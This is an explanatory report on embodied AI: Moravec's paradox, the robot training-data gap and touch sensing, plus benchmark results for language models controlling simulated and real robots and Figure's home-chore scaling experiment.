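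Their main example is a picture of about a dozen dots at the joints of a human body. Even newborns see a person in such displays, but Google's Gemini 2.0 described a constellation. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better until the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees. They believe people recognize the figure because of their experience moving their own bodies.

A lack of practice with such pictures would explain the mistakes just as well. Gemini improved from one version to the next without acquiring a body, and Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better architectures to fix failures of this type. But they think training won't give a model experience, such as feeling warm, even if it can describe heat.

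They also expect the gap to affect behavior. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, their co-author Marco Iacoboni argues that a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors if they do it no internal harm. The closest evidence in the paper comes from much simpler artificial agents, which helped each other only when researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's need affected the other.

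The proposed remedy is a set of persistent signals that track things like uncertainty and processing load. These signals wouldn't have to copy human biology, so engineers could presumably add them in software. Even if the diagnosis is right, then, a model could have the missing component without a body. It is unknown whether the component would help, because existing benchmarks measure only external embodiment. Kadambi and colleagues suggest new benchmarks, such as one in which a simulated agent must sometimes interrupt its task to rest or find food.

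### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. His early-1990s essay *The Universal Robot* recalls that when researchers first attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, although other programs already reasoned roughly as well as college freshmen.

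His explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, which animals depend on, and large parts of the human brain are highly efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. In absolute terms, reasoning is much easier than catching a ball, even though it seems harder to us.

Moravec, the paradox's author, thought the gap was temporary. He compared the human retina with vision programs and estimated that matching the retina takes a billion computations per second and matching the whole brain takes ten trillion. He judged the average computer of the time to be a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. Computers were getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so a millionfold gap would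 take about forty years to close. He expected robots with human-level perception and movement and superhuman reasoning between 2030 and 2040.

Ordinary graphics cards have been able to do ten trillion operations per second since about 2017, but robots did not become dexterous as a result. Either Moravec's estimate was too low, or robots lacked something besides computing power.

Others have since treated Moravec's paradox as a general rule that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested this rule. He argues that researchers focus on tasks that are hard for either people or machines but not both, so the pattern is bound to appear. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock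 prices. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, likewise thinks a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI.

Narayanan's best counterexample is recognizing objects in pictures. People used to cite this ancient skill as an illustration of the paradox, but they stopped after about 2012, when neural networks trained on graphics processors suddenly became much better at it. He warns that the paradox gives "false comfort" to people who assume robotics will stay hard.

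As Erdil explains in an essay for Epoch AI, the evolutionary explanation also requires that the skill mattered a great deal for survival and that a better design was possible. If both conditions hold, human movement sets a high standard, but engineers may still reach it quickly because they aren't limited to evolution's methods.

The gap between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and five dishes in 90 attempts looks like Moravec's pattern, but differences in data and feedback could also explain it. Mathematicians have written down centuries of work, and a computer can check a proof automatically, while robots have no comparable record of movements or way to check them automatically. If this is the main reason for the gap, physical skills should improve as data and feedback become available, as object recognition did.

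### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), an editorial for the journal Science Robotics. He starts with the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. Robots need a different kind of data, video paired with the motor commands that produced the movements, and the internet doesn't contain it.

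People usually create this data by teleoperation, which means steering a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, over and over again. The largest dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of such recordings, and many people and robots working together had collected it in under a year. The calculation is then

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data collected per year = 100,000 years

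This figure assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading, and that collection never speeds up. The last assumption matters a lot, because if the amount collected doubled every year, the total would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording around the clock would collect that much in ten years. The figure is useful as a measure of how little robot data existed in 2025, but not as a forecast.

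The assumption about quantity is doubtful too. People can learn to load a dishwasher with far less than 20 years of experience of any kind. Moravec would answer that evolution gave people a head start. Developers can give robots one too, by building on models that have already learned from the internet. Google's Gemini Robotics, for example, builds on the company's general model, Gemini. Such a system already contains good information about what a dishwasher is, and needs robot data mainly to learn how to move. Goldberg's calculation doesn't show how much data that takes.

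Goldberg considers three other sources of data. One is simulation, which he says works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because friction and small deformations are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Video of people is another possible source of data. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, which would fill only about a third of the gap even if all of it showed hands at work. Extracting precise three-dimensional movements from flat video is also very difficult, and Goldberg didn't expect researchers to solve that problem in the foreseeable future.

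Goldberg favors collecting data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, and the recordings are mostly of the same seven-second job. General-purpose robots would produce more varied data, but they don't exist yet. Goldberg therefore proposes starting with narrow jobs and expanding into related ones, using conventional engineering wherever learned control isn't reliable enough. Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in when they do.

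Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with people like Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang about how soon. According to The Robot Report, they expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. The data gap is therefore an argument about timing. Current training methods could be enough to produce physical skill, even if collecting the necessary data takes years.

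### What cameras cannot record

More data won't help if it is the wrong kind. When Brooks published his essay in September 2025, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and now works on wheeled warehouse robots, argues that video leaves out touch, which he considers most important for dexterity.

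He starts with machine learning's great successes in speech, images and language, where engineers could build on existing technology for recording a signal and delivering it to people elsewhere. Telephone engineers had worked out how much of a voice they could discard while a distant listener still understood it, so the compressed signal had to contain everything needed for understanding. Writing and photography had also been shown to preserve what people needed. Nobody has developed a way to record touch, store it and play it back to another person.

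Brooks then shows how much people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers anesthetized her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

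A camera might show that a finger touched a match, but not how hard it pressed. Teleoperation often has the same problem, because the operator feels little or no force back from the robot. Brooks predicts that learning from video won't produce dexterity, and that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away from profitable use.

The match experiment can also support the opposite conclusion, because the woman did light the match. It shows that losing the most sensitive part of touch can make a task slow and clumsy without making it impossible, though slowness matters more in a factory than in a kitchen. It doesn't show that vision alone is enough, since she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice.

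The test that telephone engineers applied to voices also works for robots. If a person can do a job by operating a robot with only its camera images as feedback, those images contain enough information for the job. Towel folding passes this test because the operator can see whether the gripper is holding the cloth, and an error of a centimeter or two does no harm. Brooks's argument is much stronger for jobs that a skilled operator can't do this way.

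Even there, the obstacle is missing equipment and data, and researchers are working on both. A group at MIT has built a device that mounts a robot hand next to the operator's own. The robot's fingers copy the operator's movements and record what they touch, and the operator feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data, though still far from capturing everything a human hand senses. He objects to training robots without touch, and that objection would no longer hold if someone learned to record touch well.

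### Does general intelligence need a body?

People on AI forums have argued for years about whether a system can be generally intelligent without a body. Much of the disagreement is about how to define general intelligence, and settling that wouldn't show what future models will be able to do. Under one definition, a system must be as good as a person at everything, including cooking and plumbing. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test of this sort, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Under another, a system only has to do whatever a remote worker can do with a computer, so it doesn't need a body.

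A more useful test would be to have a model that has learned only from text, images and video control an unfamiliar robot, and compare it with a human operator. Both would need the same cameras, controls and time to get used to the robot. This would separate the lack of a body from the lack of practice, since the robot provides the body and the model has never controlled one before. If the model did as well as the person, that would show physical practice isn't necessary for those tasks, but failure would be harder to interpret because the model might lack practice, spatial reasoning or speed.

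## How well do language models control robots now?

By late 2026, the best language models could control a simulated robot without extra training. On one demanding benchmark, one model solved 22% of tasks with one harness and 52% with another. Language models now outscore most networks trained specifically to move robots, though mainly on tasks where the hard part is working out what to do. They are much worse at positioning a gripper precisely. Almost all of these results come from simulators. Tests on real robots are smaller, and their results are more mixed.

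### Five ways to connect a model to a robot

A language model can drive a robot in several ways, which differ in how much of the movement other software handles:

| What the model produces | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A force for each joint | The motors apply it |
| A target position and angle for the hand | Ordinary software calculates the joint movements that get the hand there |
| A program that controls the robot | A computer runs the program, many times a second if necessary |
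| A training setup, including a reward for good behavior | A small network learns by trial and error and then controls the robot |
| Instructions or corrections for a VLA | The VLA turns them and the camera images into movements |

In robotics, a policy is whatever chooses the robot's movements from moment to moment. A VLA is a policy, and so is a language model that chooses every movement itself.

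Several of these ideas date from 2022 and 2023. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the early systems. In SayCan, a language model scored a fixed list of skills by how well they suited the request, and a second network estimated whether each skill could succeed from the robot's current situation. The robot then performed the skill with the best combined score. In Code as Policies, the model wrote Python programs that located objects, calculated positions and moved the arm. For RT-2, Google trained a vision-language model to output the movements directly, making it one of the first VLAs.

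### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Anthropic's robot-control scores of 0.115 for Opus 4 and 0.389 for Mythos Preview are averages over a set of tests called Embody. The simulated bodies in these tests ranged from a pendulum and a pair of pinball flippers to a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). The models controlled them through most of the interfaces in the table, and the results depended as much on the interface as on the model.

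Models did worst at setting joint forces. Several could write a program that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance, but none got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. These results also overstate how well the models would control a real robot, because the simulator paused while the model generated its response, whereas a real robot would keep falling. When a ready-made walking network controlled the legs and the model only had to choose speed and direction, Mythos Preview scored up to 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks.

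The arm tests used 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. The model chose each movement of the robot's hand, then received new camera images. Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 5.5% of its attempts, and many models never succeeded. They often reached the right object before failing.

Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's picture to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The cursor didn't make the model better at planning or moving, so much of its trouble had come from not knowing precisely where things were.

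### Why supervising a VLA can make it worse

Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with a VLA called MolmoAct. The VLA proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm alone, but worse than MolmoAct did on its own.

A supervisor fixes some of the VLA's mistakes but spoils some movements that would have worked. When the VLA is already good, there are few mistakes to fix and many good movements to spoil, so the supervisor can add more errors than it removes. Suppose that 99% of the VLA's movements are right, and that the supervisor catches half of the wrong ones, overrides 2% of the right ones, and chooses replacements that work half the time. Out of 10,000 movements, it fixes 25 and spoils 99, so errors rise from 100 to 174. If only 60% of the VLA's movements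 are right, the same supervisor fixes 1,000 and spoils 60, so errors fall from 4,000 to 3,060.

The results fit this explanation. Mythos Preview was the strongest model overall, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 when supervising MolmoAct on the standard tasks, because it overrode MolmoAct too often. Berman and colleagues also created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts at these tasks.

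### GPT-6 Astra against specialized networks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and several groups soon found that it was much better at controlling robots than earlier language models. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Its public leaderboard at the time listed 40 policies trained on robot data, many of them VLAs. GPT-6 Astra received images from three cameras and chose target positions for the hands, and software with no learned parts moved the arms there.

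GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 specialized policies. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 0.88% with the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain the result.

GPT-6 Astra and DM0.5 were good at different things:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, or specified by words or pictures | 31.0% | 2.1% |
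| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

The differences on single tasks were even larger. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that involves solving an equation, which no specialized policy completed. It also arranged digits into the largest possible number 60% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the best specialized policy. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialized policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the blocks already in place while reaching for the next one. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time.

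The comparison isn't entirely even, because GPT-6 Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring rules, and the specialized policies did not. This may have helped most on the tasks that are hard to understand, which are also where GPT-6 Astra did best.

Still, the general model has an advantage when the scene changes. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when objects appear in random layouts on RoboDojo, the specialized policies typically keep only 12–16% of their success, while GPT-6 Astra keeps 87%. Many of the specialized policies seem to have learned movements that work in familiar scenes, but the layout of a kitchen changes often.

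*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 26 other simulated tasks, most of which also require the robot to drive around. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 46.7% of attempts and beat six of eight specialized policies. Those policies had learned from 6,600 demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks, while GPT-6 Astra received notes and pictures from one demonstration per task. It had the highest success rate on short tasks, 73.2%, but succeeded in only 11.3% of attempts on tasks that require precise contact.

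By this time, pairing a language model with a specialized policy had begun to help. Yao and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra hand control to the VLA π0.5 and later take it back. The VLA alone succeeded in 41.4% of attempts and the pair in 53.0%. Unlike in Anthropic's arrangement, the language model didn't review every movement. The pairing also caused a new kind of failure. When GPT-6 Astra took back control, it often failed to keep the gripper closed, and the robot dropped what it was holding. The pair did no better on tasks requiring precise contact, because neither could do those alone.

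### How much of the score comes from the harness

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that Zhang and colleagues' harness was responsible for much of GPT-6 Astra's apparent clumsiness. They kept the model and changed the harness one step at a time, using 111 attempts that covered all 42 RoboDojo tasks. The score in this table includes partial credit:

| Harness | Score | Fully successful |
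|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 22.5% |
| Keeps all earlier camera images, not just the last two sets | 34.7 | 27.1% |
| Also stops each movement after 0.8 seconds so the model can look again | 38.0 | 31.0% |
| Also reports what the gripper's sensors measure | 39.8 | 33.3% |
| Also adds estimated depth images | 42.4 | 35.4% |
| Also lets the model run code, with no limit on the number of decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% |

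None of these steps trained the model or gave it a VLA to rely on. The second change, stopping early, mattered because the software that plans the arm's path occasionally swung the arm wildly across the table. In the original harness, the model received no observations until the swing was over.

The depth images came from a separate network that estimates distances from an ordinary picture. Its estimates were off by tens of centimeters, but it was usually right about which surfaces were closer. That was enough to reduce the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts. In Anthropic's tests with earlier models, depth maps had made almost no difference.

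When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it used code almost entirely for geometry. In the tube task, it picked out points on a tube in the camera image, calculated where lines from the camera through those points would meet the table, and sent the gripper there. In one layout of this task, it placed all three tubes. Zhang and colleagues had recorded no successes at the task in 50 attempts. Wang and colleagues chose the final design by its results on the same 111 attempts, so a fresh set might show a somewhat smaller gain. They also made two changes at once, adding the code and removing the limit on decisions, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

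Letting the model specify movements relative to the hand's current position lowered the score from 38.0 to 33.9, and the arm hit objects almost three times as often. *Astranomy* (2026), an early study by NVIDIA researchers of GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy, had already found that relative targets did worse. According to Espinola, Zhang and Xiang's *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), *Astranomy* tried the model in three roles: choosing the movements itself, calling tools, and supervising a pretrained policy.

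Showing GPT-6 Astra a successful demonstration didn't clearly raise its score either. In one task, the robot has to use both arms to flip a game tile and add it to a row. After seeing a demonstration, the model correctly passed the tile from one arm to the other for the first time, but it then knocked over the row while pushing the tile into place and scored zero.

Other harnesses raised the results further. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write short Python programs that moved the arm, checked the result and retried if it had failed. It succeeded in 51.6% of attempts on RoboDojo, 2.3 times its rate when it directed the hands itself. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9% when the model could study the benchmark's demonstrations in advance and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly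 tripled its success rate, because it often detected and corrected errors.

The 81.9% score isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores because the model had far more time. But it shows that GPT-6 Astra can eventually do most of these tasks, at least in a simulator, where a failed attempt breaks nothing. With the same weights, the model scores from 22% to 82% on RoboDojo depending on its harness, its preparation and the time it gets, so a single low score is weak evidence of what a model can do with a robot.

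Espinola and colleagues compared six models using the same very simple harness on LIBERO-10, ten of LIBERO's longer tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. They tested each model at three levels of reasoning effort, with 100 attempts at each level. The highest success rates were 44% for GPT-6 Astra and 43% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. More reasoning generally helped, though how much varied by model. In Anthropic's tests, extra reasoning had made little difference to most models.

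Training in simulation can also raise the scores. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained on simulated LIBERO tasks. The model averaged 74.4% over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, compared with 49.3% for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. It scored only 21.9% with little reasoning, so it still depended on reasoning about its movements.

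### The same tools in human hands

Ge and colleagues came close to directly comparing a model and a person using the same robot. They had two language models write tools for five simulated RoboDojo tasks. Each tool carries out a complete movement, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. Four models, including the two that wrote the tools, then used them, looking at the result after each movement. The models succeeded in 53.0% of attempts with the tools and 18.0% when they directed the robot's fingertips themselves.

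Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the models, succeeding in 15 of 25 attempts. A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25, so the robot and its tools were good enough for nearly all of these attempts, and the model mostly lacked skill in using them. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one operator and few attempts. The person also used a different interface from the model and may have had more practice with it.

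Part of the improvement from the tools is specific to one task, swapping blocks. The tools included a ready-made procedure for much of that task, and success rose from 0% to between 80% and 100%. But the models' own decisions also mattered. With the same tools, two of the models succeeded in 56% of attempts when they could decide what to do after each movement, but in 24% when Ge and colleagues had them write a complete program in advance.

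### A humanoid in a simulated home

The test with the dishwasher, AA-Robotics-Sim, is harder in some ways because the robot has to walk and use two hands with fingers. It includes ten household and light industrial tasks, with ten scored attempts at each after the practice rounds. Artificial Analysis reports these results for the top three models:

| Model | Score with partial credit | Successes in 100 attempts |
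|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Some tasks were close to solved. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package, and most models could usually play a full melody on a toy piano. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three tasks: playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor belt. A language model can therefore be precise enough to fit parts together in some cases, at least when it can practice and write code.

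At the other extreme, the robot succeeded with only five dishes in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task. It did even worse at laundry, where it had to move clothes from a chair into a washing machine and no attempt ended with any clothes inside.

The difference probably comes from how predictable the objects are. Piano keys are rigid and always the same distance apart, so a program that has found the keyboard can work out where to press. A dish can slip or turn in the robot's fingers, and the robot has to set it between the prongs of a rack at the correct angle. Clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them, so a program can't rely on positions it calculated a moment earlier.

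### Which movements fail

A success rate doesn't show what went wrong. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-6 Astra's individual actions in 12 benchmarks. The model had to state the purpose of each action, such as grasping a cup by its handle, and another copy of the model judged from the images whether the action had achieved it. People independently checked 400 of the actions. They agreed with the model's verdict on 79% at first, and on over 90% after rechecking the ones where they had disagreed. Most of the benchmarks run in simulators, but they also include desk tasks on a real two-armed robot, so the following figures combine simulated and real results.

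Grasping was the most common problem in nine of the ten benchmarks that didn't focus on touch. About three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it caught only the edge of the object or closed beside or above it. The model had found the right object but was slightly off in depth or to one side. This fits the results of the other tests, which improved with Anthropic's cursor and Wang and colleagues' depth images, both of which give the model better information about distance. In another 9.5% of grasp failures, the model dropped the object and continued the lift or move without it.

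In tasks with a tight fit, such as plugging in a connector, the main problem was alignment. GPT-6 Astra usually picked up the connector and brought it to the socket, but couldn't align it over the last few millimeters using only camera images. This supports Brooks's argument that dexterity depends on touch, although better cameras or more practice might also help.

The model was good at recovering from mistakes. It eventually fixed 57.7% of its failed actions, and about half of its successful attempts included at least one failure. But it recovered from only about one in three alignment failures, and giving it more actions didn't change that. An agent that can retry a missed grasp may still be unable to correct an error too small for it to see.

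Only 0.2% of the failures involved acting on the wrong object, which suggests that the model almost always identifies the right one, though the figure somewhat understates such mistakes. Du and colleagues compared each action with the purpose the model had stated, so if the model chose the wrong object and then handled it as stated, the action counted as a success. In one of Espinola and colleagues' tests, a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, made this kind of mistake when it put a bottle of ketchup in a basket instead of a can of soup and declared the task complete.

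### Results on real robots

Tests on real robots take longer and can break things, so they involve far fewer attempts. In the summer of 2026, Berman and colleagues connected several models to a real four-legged robot. One task was to walk to a table marked with a large blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and walked the robot toward the glass until someone stopped it. No model completed a loop around the office hallways. Some missed the turns, and others proceeded as if they had already turned.

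GPT-6 Astra does better on simple jobs with a robot arm. Ge and colleagues cite an independent test by the group Robocurve in which the model placed a block correctly in 19 of 20 attempts, taking 2.5 minutes on average. In Ge and colleagues' own tests on a real two-armed robot, language models used the tools to fold cloth and play tic-tac-toe with a person, completing all three games.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to follow their simulated RoboDojo tests with the official tests on real hardware, but stopped because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. In the attempts they kept, the model seemed to understand the tasks better than it could carry them out safely. They had no success rate to report, so we can't tell how much worse the model did on real hardware than in the simulator.

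The broadest set of real tests is in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which covers eight robot setups, including single arms, pairs of arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. GPT-6 Astra could operate all of them. It was particularly good at grasping objects on a table and could move a camera to see something it needed, but it had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

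The two methods that raised its simulated RoboDojo score to 81.9% were much harder to use on real robots. Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect because someone has to record them on the specific robot being used. Taking ten times as many steps is often impossible because the hardware has mechanical and safety limits and some tasks have to be finished in time.

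## Does physical skill grow with scale?

A language model's loss falls so regularly with compute that developers can forecast it. If physical skill improved with scale in a similar way, more money and time would fix most of robots' clumsiness. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that more data and better general models both help. But there is hardly any evidence on how much more data a robot needs to go from finishing half its jobs to finishing nearly all of them. Some obstacles, such as a gripper too wide for the task, are also outside the model.

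### Housework in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the robot maker Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, had its humanoid robot do chores in them, and scored the results itself. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the results along with a write-up called *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Helix 2.5 is the neural network that controls the robot.

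"Zero-shot" here means that Figure had collected no data in these homes and that the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. The chores were not new. Figure had trained the network on each of them in other places. A trial counted as a failure if the robot ran out of time, if a person had to step in for safety, or if any part of the chore was left undone. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results by chore:

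| Chore | Required for success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and cover in the right place | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%). The strict scoring understates how well the robot performs single movements. If it succeeds or fails on each item independently, a 62% success rate for four towels means about 89% per towel, and 40% for a room with 14 toys means about 94% per toy.

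The robot's success depended mostly on what it had learned before it practiced these chores. Figure pays people to film themselves doing everyday tasks, and it trained Helix 2.5 on this collection, called Index, before training it on the chores. An otherwise identical network not trained on Index succeeded in only 9% of trials. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, so the network must have learned a good deal from videos of people doing other tasks.

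The 9% result is a low bar, though, because that network started from random weights. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from internet text and pictures, as Figure did with its previous system, Helix 02. The comparison shows that Index is much better than nothing, but not whether it is better than the usual starting point. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 is more useful. Figure reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore-specific data to reach a similar success rate, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

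### What the scaling curve measures

Figure also trained four networks on different amounts of Index data, in the ratio 1:2:4:8, keeping network size and chore training the same. Each doubling of the data made the networks better at predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the three smaller runs to forecast the largest run's loss, and was off by 0.54% of the total change in loss between the smallest and largest runs.

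This is the same kind of regularity that made language models worth scaling, and Figure calls it the first such law for transfer from people to humanoid robots. But the curve tracks prediction error, and Figure has published success rates only for training with none of the Index data and with all of it. So it is unclear whether another doubling would raise the success rate from 56% to 58% or to 75%. Three doublings are also a small basis for forecasting the next ten. The networks were all the same size, so the experiment didn't test whether larger ones would do better.

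In 2025, the start-up Generalist published curves for its model GEN-0 that related performance on later tasks to model size and training compute as well as data, as 极客公园 notes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA meant for homes that were not in its training data, and argues that robotics' biggest challenge is coping with new settings, not dexterity. *Pi0.5 (pi-zero-point-five)*, an unsigned summary of that work, says the model's performance leveled off after about 100 training environments. If that is right, the robot could have been doing as well in unfamiliar kitchens as in familiar ones. More kitchens would then stop helping, but the robot could still improve by reducing failures with other causes, such as poor grasping.

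Figure is betting on much more data. By early September 2026, Index was receiving 35 minutes of video per second, or 2,100 years of video per year. At that rate, collecting the 100,000 years in Goldberg's data-gap estimate would take 48 years. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that Figure plans to expand collection a hundredfold, which would cut that time to about six months. Goldberg doubted that video of people could soon replace robot data, but Helix 2.5 suggests he was too pessimistic, at least for towels and toys.

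Two competitors were unimpressed. One, Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics is also developing a home robot, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Sunday had reported that its system folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts. Each attempt was a single garment, so the fair comparison is with Figure's 89% success rate per towel, not its 62%. Even so, Figure's system failed about one time in nine, and Sunday's about one in a hundred. But the two tests used different robots and items, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

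Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded a company that makes motion-control systems for robots, considers Figure's numbers proof that robots trained by imitation can't generalize. By his definition, a robot generalizes only if it succeeds every time in a new place. People don't always meet that standard either, and applying it obscures the most informative result, that one change in training raised success in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. Figure's next few training runs should show whether the rate keeps rising.

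### Do better general models control robots better?

Michael's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) described the link between language models and robotics as weak. Robotics labs were mostly scaling up their own networks on their own data. They used small vision-language models to interpret commands and identify objects, and these models already did so well enough that a stronger language model rarely led to a better robot. Michael thought a sufficiently capable model might change this, either by controlling robots itself or by greatly improving how developers train robot models.

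The first of these was happening within three months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, led its Robot Intelligence Index on November 23, 2026, ahead of every network designed specifically to control robots. The index combines the results of many robot policies on many benchmarks. Playground runs the index and also offers to evaluate developers' models.

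The ratings work much like chess ratings. If one policy is rated d points above another, the odds that it gets the higher score on a benchmark are

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 means 2 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2051. The VLA π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, is rated about 1250, so GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore it with odds of about 100 to 1.

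Over two years, the leading policy's odds against π0 doubled about every five months. Since the start of September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks, but this recent rate is a poor guide to the trend because it covers only twelve weeks and most of the gain came near the end. The odds stayed near 20 to 1 through several new leaders, then rose to 50 to 1 with Claude Fable 5.2 and to 104 to 1 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released eight days later.

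The odds also don't show how much a robot can do. A policy that completes 2% of tasks will almost always outscore one that completes none. Playground measures ability more directly, using the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time on five benchmarks followed since January 2025. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Progress accelerated on this measure too, but more than half of the tasks are still below the 80% threshold.

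### Coding skill and robot skill

Language models usually control robots by writing code, so models that program better should also control robots better. Across 21 language models, the rank correlation between the index rating and the average result on 13 coding benchmarks is 0.81. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) So up to the fall of 2026, a lab could improve its models' robot control without working on robots.

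The newest leaders are far better with robots than their coding results predict. Playground fitted a trend between coding results and robot ratings to 13 models released before October 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend, equivalent to 9-to-1 odds of beating a typical model with the same coding skill, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it. Also accounting for general intelligence, measured by another Artificial Analysis index, reduces these leads only to 362 and 186 points. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an average coding percentile of 84, up from 64 for Gemini 4 Argon, but its robot rating is only 70 points higher. The rating rose 317 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the coding percentile rose from 79 to 86.

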